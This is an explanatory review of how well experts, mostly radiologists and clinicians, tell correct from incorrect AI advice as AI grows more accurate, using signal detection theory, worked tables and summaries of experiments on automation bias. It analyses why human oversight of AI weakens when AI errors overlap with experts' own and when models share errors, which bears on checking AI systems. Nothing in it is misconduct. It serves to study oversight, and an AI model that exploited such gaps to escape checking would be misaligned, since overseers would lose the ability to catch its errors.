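# How well experts tell correct from incorrect AI advice as AI becomes more accurate

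## What it means to tell good AI advice from bad, and how it is measured

Specialists in many fields now make decisions with advice from an AI system, which researchers call AI-assisted decision-making. In radiology, for instance, software analyses a scan and displays a finding or a probability of disease, and a radiologist who has seen the same scan writes the final report. One common reason for keeping the expert in charge is that the AI will sometimes be wrong and the expert should notice. Researchers have studied whether doctors, judges and other professionals do notice.

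Suppose a radiologist reads a head scan as normal and the software marks a small bleed. If she defers to the software, she corrects her own mistake when it is right and adopts its mistake when it is wrong. As long as she is the better reader, standing by her own reading is a sensible default. Once the AI is more accurate than she is, most of their disagreements on a yes-or-no question will be her errors, and she has to find the exceptions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers by psychologists and other researchers, asks how often doctors who diagnose 80% of cases correctly will know which diagnoses are wrong from an AI that gets 90% right. The question is whether experts can still accept an AI's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong after it has become more accurate than they are, or whether their choices about when to overrule it become no better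 than chance.

### Two acceptance rates and d′

Discrimination means accepting correct AI advice more often than incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a similar definition but adds that people must also act on the difference they perceive. Measuring discrimination means comparing the acceptance rate when right, which is the share of correct advice that an expert accepts, with the acceptance rate when wrong, which is the share of incorrect advice that she accepts. If the two rates are equal, for example 70% each, her discrimination is at chance.

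The usual way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of 1950s work on signals in noisy communication channels. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes its later use on baggage screeners and on the diagnosis of disease from medical images. In that theory's vocabulary, the acceptance rate when right is the "hit rate" and the acceptance rate when wrong is the "false alarm rate". Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each case gives the expert some amount of evidence that the advice is correct. The evidence is stronger on average when the advice really is correct, but it varies from case to case, and the expert accepts whenever it passes her threshold. If the evidence follows one bell curve for correct advice and another of the same width for incorrect advice, the distance between their centres is d′ ("d-prime"):

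d′ = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

Here z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale, so rates of 95% and 85% give a d′ of 0.61, while 55% and 45% give only 0.25. A d′ of 0 means that experts tell correct from incorrect advice no better than chance.

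The same two rates also yield the expert's response bias, her general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality:

c = −½ [z(acceptance when right) + z(acceptance when wrong)]

A negative c means that the expert accepts advice readily, and a positive c means that she tends to reject it. Some researchers express discrimination as an area under the curve, Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses z and turns a position back into a share. The area is the share of pairs that the expert should get right if she is shown one correct and one incorrect piece of advice and asked which is which. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

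An invented example shows why the two rates must be kept separate. An AI advises two doctors on the same 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and is right on 80 of them. Dr. Adler accepts nearly all of its advice, while Dr. Brandt decides case by case.

| | Dr. Adler | Dr. Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 19 of 20 (95%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
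| Final diagnoses right | 77 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| d′ | 0 | 1.23 |
| c | −1.64 | −0.23 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Both doctors finish with 77 correct diagnoses, three fewer than the AI alone. Adler's five overrides (final decisions against the AI's advice) replaced four correct answers with wrong ones and corrected one error, which is what random overriding would produce. No change of threshold can therefore raise Adler's score above 80. Brandt can tell good advice from bad, but she overrides too often for an AI this accurate. With the same d′ and the best threshold for advice that is right 80% of the time, she would accept about 96% of the correct advice and 70% of the incorrect, and get 83 diagnoses right.

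An accurate AI makes few errors, so the acceptance rate for wrong advice is usually estimated less precisely than the rate for correct advice. Brandt's 35%, for example, rests on 20 cases and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. An expert who accepts none of the wrong advice has no finite d′, because z of zero is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, uses the standard remedy of adding half a case to each count, so that 0 of 20 becomes 0.5 of 21. It also counts a corrected error as the "hit", whereas the formulas above count accepted correct advice. This reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

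### Disagreements and all cases

The example left out what the doctors thought before they saw the advice. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor is right in 80, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. She has already reached the same answer in 72 of the 90 cases where the AI is right, and has made the same mistake in 2 of the 10 where it is wrong. They disagree in the other 26 cases, of which the AI is right in 18 and wrong in 8.

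If she settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, she accepts 9 of the 18 correct pieces of advice she disagreed with and 4 of the 8 incorrect ones, so her discrimination in disagreements is at chance. Over all 100 cases, however, she accepts 81 of 90 correct pieces of advice (90%) and 6 of 10 incorrect ones (60%), which gives a d′ of 1.03 and an area under the curve of 0.77. This overall discrimination comes entirely from the diagnostic skill she used before the advice appeared.

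Discrimination on all cases is the right measure for someone who wants to know how many of the AI's errors will reach patients, because an error gets through whether the doctor made the same mistake herself or the AI persuaded her to accept it. Discrimination in disagreements isolates the decision to override, and is a better test of whether an expert knows when to overrule a better-performing AI. However, it rests on fewer cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people and AI disagreed about a third of the time.

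It also requires the expert to answer before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out two measures that researchers often report when they have these initial answers. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is incorrect. In a yes-or-no task, if we count only cases where the initial answer and the advice disagree, relative AI reliance is the acceptance rate for correct advice, and relative self-reliance is one minus the acceptance rate for incorrect advice.

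Asking people to answer before they see the advice may itself change how they treat it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. At zero accuracy, participants who answered before seeing the advice got 52% right, while those who saw it from the start got 65% right, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

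### Why accuracy, trust and override counts are poor substitutes

Many studies report only how accurate people are with the AI's help, which depends on the AI's accuracy and on response bias as well as on discrimination. The coin-tossing doctor rises from 80 correct diagnoses to 85 because she now follows a better diagnostician half the time they differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw the separate assessments behind the AI's advice, one from photographs and one from specifications, followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). These rates imply that correct decisions rose from about 62% to 67% while d′ rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, so the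 gain came mostly from a greater willingness to follow the AI.

Response bias can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Participants who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as those who worked alone, but they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The "signal" in this experiment was the theme, not the correctness of the advice. Knowledge of the task was associated with better discrimination but had no effect on the threshold, so expertise did not protect against the shift.

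Trust ratings measure discrimination even less directly, because they sum up a person's attitude to the system rather than how well the person tells one piece of advice from another. They also do not reliably follow the quality of the advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people invented AI advice on classifying images and made it much worse partway through, yet self-reported trust went up afterwards. In the heart-sound experiment, trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 when the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. When asked directly afterwards, 37.5% of the participants said they had noticed the system becoming less reliable.

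The number of overrides is more obviously flawed, because it counts good and bad overrides together. Brandt overrode the AI 29 times, and 13 of those overrides corrected an error. A colleague who overrode 29 cases at random would correct about 6 errors. An auditor who looked only at the total would think the two equally watchful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as only the probability that a person follows the AI, and distinguishes between losses due to following it too much or too little and losses due to failing to tell cases apart.

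### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can obtain wrong advice by running a working AI system and keeping the errors it makes naturally, or they can plant errors by showing a false output on a case whose true answer they know. Planting lets them include as many errors as they need for their statistical analysis without asking physicians to read a large number of cases. For example, an AI that is right 95% of the time makes only 20 errors in 400 cases.

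A doctor will look better at catching AI mistakes in a study that plants them at random than in one that uses the AI's own errors. Random planting puts most false outputs on ordinary cases, which experts can judge unaided, while an AI's own mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, such as a faint shadow or an atypical lesion. In a hypothetical set of cases, 80% are easy and doctors working unaided get 95% of them right, while the rest are hard and doctors get 60% right. A doctor's own reading would then contradict 88% of errors planted at random. If three quarters of the AI's own errors fell on hard cases, the same doctor's reading would contradict only 69% of them.

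There is evidence that natural errors behave this way. Berger and colleagues took cases where one person and the AI disagreed, and looked at how another person had answered without seeing the AI's advice. That second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. So when one person correctly disagreed with the AI, another person in the same study more often than not made the AI's mistake.

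Experimenters can make planted errors hard to detect by choosing difficult cases or inventing plausible mistakes. In the last step of the heart-sound experiment, participants got only 58% right, even though every piece of advice was wrong and the sound did not match the picture on the screen. But when a study plants errors without regard to difficulty, experts probably tell good advice from bad more accurately than they would if the errors were the AI's own.

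### Oversight as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating human oversight of AI in general, not just advice-taking, as a task of detecting errors and analysing it with signal detection theory. They argue that oversight can reduce an AI system's risks only if the overseer reliably detects its errors. Success depends on the overseer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell errors from sound outputs, and response bias, which is the readiness to report an error given the perceived evidence. The paper also counts unfair outputs as errors, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs are unfair.

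The proposal is useful in practice because it separates remedies that people easily confuse. Telling overseers to be wary may only shift their threshold, so that they reject more correct and incorrect advice alike. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice, and these participants did worse, if anything, than those given neutral instructions. Better training or better information about the case might raise sensitivity.

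*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to describe monitoring but treats intervention as a separate step, for which the overseer also needs authority, skill and a workable way to act. Studies of advice mostly record final decisions, which combine the two steps. A radiologist who suspects that an output is wrong but signs the report anyway, because she is short of time or unsure of her standing, is recorded the same way as one who noticed nothing. When final decisions separate correct from incorrect advice no better than chance, they are therefore stronger evidence that oversight is ineffective than that experts can't tell the difference.

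*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that, under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to override outputs when necessary and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. To do this, they must be able to tell which outputs to override.

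## Why a more accurate AI could be harder to check

A radiologist can check an AI's reading of a scan by reading the scan herself and seeing whether the two answers match. If the AI gives no reasons for its answer, she may have no other way to check it. This method is simple enough to analyse exactly. As the AI improves, its errors become harder to spot if the remaining ones fall on cases that experts also get wrong, but not merely because there are fewer of them.

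### Checking the AI by answering the case alone

Suppose an expert answers each yes-or-no question herself before looking at the AI's answer. She accepts the AI's answer if it matches hers and rejects it if it doesn't. Her accuracy is a1 on the cases where the AI is right and a0 on the cases where it is wrong.

When the AI is right, she agrees with it exactly when she is right too, so her acceptance rate when right is a1. When the AI is wrong, she agrees with it exactly when she has made the same mistake, so her acceptance rate when wrong is 1 − a0. Her discrimination is therefore

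d′ = z(a1) − z(1 − a0) = z(a1) + z(a0)

The second step uses the symmetry of the bell curve, which makes z(1 − a0) equal to −z(a0).

If the expert's errors are independent of the AI's, she is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, and d′ is 2z(expert accuracy), which does not depend on the AI's accuracy. For an expert who is right 80% of the time, d′ is 1.68. She will agree with 80% of the AI's correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, whether the AI is right 80% or 99% of the time.

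This d′ measures how well the expert distinguishes correct from incorrect advice across all cases. When she and the AI disagree, she doesn't distinguish them at all, because she rejects the advice every time. To do better in those cases, she needs something besides her first answer, such as a sense of how sure she was.

### When the remaining errors are hard for experts too

As an AI improves, it probably stops making mistakes on clear cases first. A larger share of its remaining errors is then on hard cases, where the expert also does badly, so a0 falls.

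The table below shows the effect on an expert who is right 80% of the time overall. The values of a0 are assumed for illustration, and the values of a1 follow from them because her overall accuracy has to remain 80%.

| AI accuracy | Expert accuracy where the AI is wrong (a0, assumed) | Expert accuracy where the AI is right (a1) | d′ | d′ if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 85% | 1.29 | 1.68 |
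| 90% | 50% | 83% | 0.97 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 40% | 82% | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| 98% | 25% | 81% | 0.21 | 1.68 |

The expert's skill is the same in every row, but by the last row she can barely tell correct advice from incorrect. Her ability to tell them apart would fall to chance only if a1 = 1 − a0, which would mean that she also answers incorrectly in about 81% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

That condition is hard to meet. If a case is difficult but not misleading, the worst she can do on a yes-or-no question is guess, which gives an a0 of 50%. Even then, her d′ with a nearly perfect AI would be about 0.84. a0 falls well below 50% only if the AI's remaining errors are on cases that mislead experts, such as a malignant lesion with all the usual features of a benign one. An AI whose errors reflect experts' own misconceptions could therefore reduce her to chance, while one that fails only where the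 evidence is thin would be harder to check than the independent case suggests but would still leave her above chance.

### Why overrides go wrong more often even if discrimination holds

A second effect of rising accuracy is that the expert is the one who is wrong in a larger share of disagreements, even if the expert and the AI don't tend to make the same errors. If their errors are independent and the expert is right 80% of the time, an AI with 80% accuracy is right in half of all disagreements, and an AI with 99% accuracy is right in 96% of them.

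Suppose she accepts 34% of the correct advice she initially disagreed with and 20% of the incorrect advice, the average rates Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets. These rates give a d′ of 0.43. If they stay the same while the AI improves, her overrides get steadily worse.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Overrides that are correct | d′ in disagreements |
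|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 69% | 35% | 0.43 |
| 95% | 83% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 99% | 96% | 5% | 0.43 |

In this example, the doctors judge the AI as well as they did when most of their overrides were correct. But a hospital that audited the overrides and found that 95% were mistakes might conclude that its doctors could no longer judge the AI.

It makes sense for experts to override a more accurate AI less often, but they then let through a larger share of its errors. If an expert has the full d′ of 1.68 on all cases and sets her threshold to get as many final answers right as possible, she would reject about 51% of the AI's errors when it is right 80% of the time, 18% when it is right 95% of the time and 3% when it is right 99% of the time. She would be more willing to override if missing a disease were worse than a false alarm, but she would still reject a smaller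 share of the AI's errors as it became more accurate.

On a yes-or-no question, each time an expert correctly overrides the AI, the two together gain one right answer compared with the AI alone, and each mistaken override loses one. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that if the AI is more accurate than the expert, and she never changes an answer they both gave, the two together beat the AI only if more than half of her overrides are correct. They checked this against seven clinical datasets, five of them with a simulated AI. In the four where the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, the share of correct overrides was between 39% and 49% by the paper's counts, and the clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the three where the unaided clinicians were slightly more accurate, the share was between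 59% and 83%, and the clinicians with AI did better than either alone.

Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's ability to correct it. Their own counts suggest that the pattern comes from how often the AI is wrong rather than from a change in people's judgment. In one dataset, clinicians judged the risk of bleeding from endoscopy videos with an AI about ten percentage points more accurate than they were. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 37% of correct and 15% of incorrect advice, a d′ of 0.68, and 39% of their overrides were correct. In another dataset from the same project, clinicians graded ulcerative colitis with an AI about three points less accurate than they were. They accepted 34% of correct and 22% of incorrect advice, a d′ of 0.34, yet 59% of their overrides were correct. More of their overrides were correct,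 even though they were worse at telling good advice from bad, because their AI was wrong in a larger share of the disagreements.

### Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

Whether discrimination itself falls depends on a0. Researchers can measure a0 by having people answer without seeing the AI's output, then sorting the cases by whether the AI was right.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports figures close to the 90% row of the first table. In the study, 120 people and several language models chose the better of two explanations for everyday events, with 160 items in all. People were right on 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and on 47.8% of those it got wrong. These rates imply that the model was right about 89% of the time, and that people who checked it by comparing its answers with their own would have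 a d′ of 0.88. If their errors were independent of the model's, d′ would be 1.60.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, on topics such as factual claims, deception by AI systems and unsafe plans. They used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. When Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong, the human answer was right 36.7% of the time. The table shows these results alongside the pooled data of Berger and colleagues and the smallest of the clinical datasets, in which seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures.

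| Study | AI accuracy | Human accuracy where the AI is right | Human accuracy where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 65% | 76% | 37% |
| Berger and colleagues | 77% | 73% | 57% |
| Campagner and colleagues, spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Arthur | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The orthopaedists' errors did not overlap with the AI's, but they saw only 12 images, so the AI can't have failed on many. In the other three studies, people did clearly worse where the AI failed. The rows do not show a trend, because the tasks and people differ, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that their models found hard. Some of the overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, a person and an AI who both answer correctly will seem to share an error, and such cases matter more as the AI's real errors become rare.

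Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, examined how much a less accurate person can overlap with a machine and still contribute. In their study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted the same noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". A statistical model then combined pairs of answers, weighting each by its stated confidence. The model's estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

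In their model, each party receives a noisy signal about the right answer. Call the person's signal strength H, the machine's M and the correlation between them ρ. It follows from their formula that adding the person to the machine increases the squared strength of the combined signal by

(H − ρM)² / (1 − ρ²)

A person whose signal is weaker than the machine's therefore still helps as long as H is larger than ρM. If the correlation is 0.4, the person's signal has to be more than 40% as strong as the machine's.

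Steyvers and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a person and a machine together had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Their predictions used correlations of 0.33 between person and machine and 0.71 between machines. At those values, the person's signal would have to be at least about 72% as strong as the machine's to pass the test. Even with no correlation between person and machine, it would have to be at least about 41% as strong. A less accurate expert can therefore add something, but only if the accuracy gap is limited. These results also assume that a computer combines the two judgments. An expert who decides for herself when to override the machine may not extract the same information.

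There is good evidence that AI models share more errors with one another as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between models' capability and the similarity of their mistakes, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Shared errors make it harder to use one AI to check another, but they do not show that AI errors are becoming more like human ones. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between the two models they tested.

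People can still easily spot some of the errors that very capable models make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and across all the models most wrong answers involved visual perception. Individual people, tested on a quarter of the questions, were right 90.8% of the time. But the researchers had kept only questions that most people answered correctly and at least one model got wrong, so the test shows that such errors exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

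None of these studies tested the same people with successive generations of AI on the same task. There is good evidence that people and AI share errors, but the steady fall of a0 in the first table is still an assumption.

Seeing an AI's suggestions may also lead people to make more of the same errors as the AI. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, the raters' accuracy where Sonnet was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Where Sonnet was right, it rose by 7.3 percentage points. The conditions were not randomised, so the assistance may not explain the whole change. Still, an expert who sees the advice before forming her own view may have a lower a0 than one who answers first.

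### What else the expert can go on

The formula assumes that the question is yes-or-no and that the expert can check the AI's answer only against her own. Several things can make her a better checker than the formula predicts.

AI advice can be easier to check when there are more possible answers. Two doctors who both misdiagnose a rash may name different diseases, so a match between expert and AI is stronger evidence that both are right. In the 95% row of the first table, the expert is also wrong in 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If she chose the same wrong answer as the AI in only half of those cases, she would accept 30% of its wrong advice, and her d′ would be 1.44 instead of 0.67.

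An expert will do better than usual on an AI's errors if the AI fails mainly because it lacks facts that she has. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described what became known as a "broken leg" case, in which a formula predicts well whether a man will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg. With an AI that is right 95% of the time and an a0 of 90%, the expert in the first table would have a d′ of 2.10, higher than with independent errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when a person's errors are negatively correlated with the AI's, she can find strategies that guarantee an improvement even if she is unsure how good her information is relative to the AI's.

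The AI can also indicate which of its answers are doubtful. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analyse an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI when its confidence makes it more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise uses her own answer. Let h be her accuracy, A the AI's accuracy and s the distance between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Her final accuracy is then

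h[AΦ(r) + (1 − A)Φ(r + s)] + A[1 − Φ(r)], where r = [logit(h) − logit(A)]/s − s/2

The first part covers the cases she decides herself, and the second covers the cases where she follows the AI and it is right. Logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

A less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence is more informative. Li and Steyvers confirmed this in an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. People advised by an AI that was right 66% of the time, but whose confidence carried no information, got 67% of their final answers right. Those advised by an AI that was right 55% of the time, but whose confidence almost perfectly separated its right and wrong answers, got 78% right.

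Informative confidence from an AI helps an expert less when the AI is much more accurate than she is. Shi and colleagues measured how well Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and found an area under the curve of 0.73. By Li and Steyvers's formula, confidence that informative would let an expert who is right 80% of the time reach 85.4% with an equally accurate AI. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would reach 95.1%, only 0.1 percentage points above the AI alone. Confidence would have to become much more informative as accuracy rises to make a meaningful difference with such an AI. Li and Steyvers did find that more accurate models tend to have more informative confidence, with a correlation of 0.84 across 102 versions of older open models on a reading test.

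Automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers have had mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining human and AI fact-checks according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups on a wider range of tasks. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better.

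The formula matters least where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are factors of a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer. Computer-checked proofs make this kind of checking possible in advanced mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention work on the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step of a proof. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof can still rely on the check if she confirms that the formal statement means what it should. Her own accuracy on the problem, and so a0, does not affect whether the program catches an invalid step.

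Most professional judgments have no such test, but an AI can sometimes supply evidence that is easier to assess than the original question. For example, a radiologist can more easily check whether a marked shadow was on last year's scan than decide whether it is cancer, though that may not settle the diagnosis. Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI fact-checker more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence than when it gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems may increasingly have to produce evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can verify.

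## Radiologists given deliberately wrong advice

When an AI marks a lesion on a scan, a radiologist usually has to judge the mark from the same image the AI analysed. Several research teams have tested how well radiologists do this by giving them deliberately wrong suggestions. In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and told the radiologists that software had produced them.

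### A simulated AI for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide the next steps in a woman's care. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), shows an interface with a loading screen and a heatmap for each image. The system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and an incorrect one for 12 of the remaining 40.

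Eleven of the radiologists had an average of five months' experience with mammograms, another eleven had 13 months and five had almost 11 years, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the advice was correct, but a large difference when it was incorrect.

| Experience | Right when advice was correct | Right when advice was incorrect | Highest possible acceptance of incorrect advice | Lowest possible d′ |
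|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | −0.02 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.21 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.81 |

A radiologist who gives the right category after correct advice has accepted that advice, so the first column of percentages is the acceptance rate for correct advice. The acceptance rate for incorrect advice is less certain, because a radiologist who answers wrongly may have chosen a different wrong category from the AI's. The last two columns are based on the assumption that every wrong answer after incorrect advice matched the AI's. On that assumption, inexperienced readers accepted correct and incorrect advice equally often, so their discrimination between the two was at chance.

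They may have done better than that. When the advice was correct, each of the three groups chose a different category 18% to 20% of the time. If they were equally likely to choose a wrong category other than the advised one when the advice was incorrect, d′ would be about 0.6 for inexperienced readers, 0.7 for moderately experienced readers and 1.3 for very experienced readers. The ranking by experience is the same either way, though the figure for the very experienced group is based on only five people.

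Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read any mammograms without the AI, so nobody can calculate the accuracy gap. It is also unclear how many of the wrong answers the advice caused, since some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway. Nor can anyone use the results to measure discrimination in disagreements, which requires each radiologist's answer before seeing the advice.

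Overriding the AI made little difference to the very experienced radiologists' accuracy and lowered that of the inexperienced ones. The AI gave 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions, so it was right on 70% of these mammograms. Going by their accuracy rates, the very experienced radiologists replaced about five correct answers with wrong ones and corrected five or six errors, finishing at about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists replaced about six correct answers, corrected two or three errors and finished at about 62%, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a score of two.

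### Readings that were right without the AI

In a 2023 experiment in Rhode Island, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session, to provide a baseline. In the other three they saw invented AI results, which were right for 78 images, missed four cancers and raised eight false alarms. The researchers left one radiologist out of the analysis for suspecting that the study was really about the radiologists' behaviour.

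| Session | Cancers missed, where the AI missed them too | Healthy patients sent for CT, where the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The same people read the same images, so difficult cases can't explain the change. Wrong advice overturned readings that would have been right. When the results stayed on file, the radiologists lost, on balance, about 31% of their correct readings of the four cancers and about 71% of their correct readings of the eight healthy patients. They were much easier to sway on the healthy patients, whose images they had already disagreed about. These estimates are rough because they come from only five readers and 12 images. For instance, the 95% confidence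 interval around the 51.4% runs from 19.4% to 82.3%.

Across all 12 errors, the radiologists' decisions matched the AI's wrong answer about 35% of the time when they had not seen that answer, and 68% when they had seen it and it stayed on file. The radiologists were also more accurate with correct advice than without AI, so part of the increase came from a general willingness to follow the software. The error rates alone are therefore not enough to calculate d′.

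The radiologists sent more healthy patients for CT when they thought the AI's result would be kept on file, leaving a record of any disagreement. The images and AI results were the same in both conditions, so the radiologists probably saw no less evidence of an error when the result was kept. This suggests that they did not always act on their own judgment.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, heard the same concern from two radiologists, who said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Nine radiologists in the study looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without a commercial AI. The wrong advice came from genuine errors by the AI. The researchers picked ten scans on which it had raised a false alarm, for instance by marking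 a harmless loop in a vessel.

Without the AI, inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm where the AI had wrongly marked one. With the AI, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 of 30 readings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could have changed a group's result.

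With the AI, the inexperienced readers found 100% of the aneurysms, up from 69%, but their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%. Because the AI had marked something on all 20 scans, the figures with AI roughly measure how often the readers accepted its true findings and rejected its false ones. The results imply that the inexperienced readers' ability to separate aneurysms from harmless vessels rose from a d′ of about 1.4 alone to about 2.6 with the AI. The very experienced readers reached about 3.4. These values are all far higher than those for mammograms, perhaps because a mark on a vessel shows the reader exactly where to look. The researchers also found their cases by searching old radiology reports, which probably favoured false alarms that another radiologist had already recognised.

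However, wrong AI advice can sway even very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms, chosen to include an unusually large number of a commercial AI's errors. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images.

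However, the readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The AI marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so many of its false alarms may have been mild. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI marked regions with scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it, and the low scores may have reassured them.

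The unaided results also suggest how much a real AI's errors can overlap with an expert's. Readers working alone were right on about 46% of the cases that the AI got wrong (the average of the two medians). In the chest X-ray experiment, where the researchers chose the errors, the figure was about 65%. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but we would expect a difference in this direction if planted errors are easier to catch.

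### Advice before or after the first reading

An expert who sees the AI's advice before examining a case may never form an independent view, while one who examines the case first may still drop a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. In psychology, anchoring is the influence of an earlier figure or opinion on a later judgment, and an AI's suggestion can have this effect in either order.

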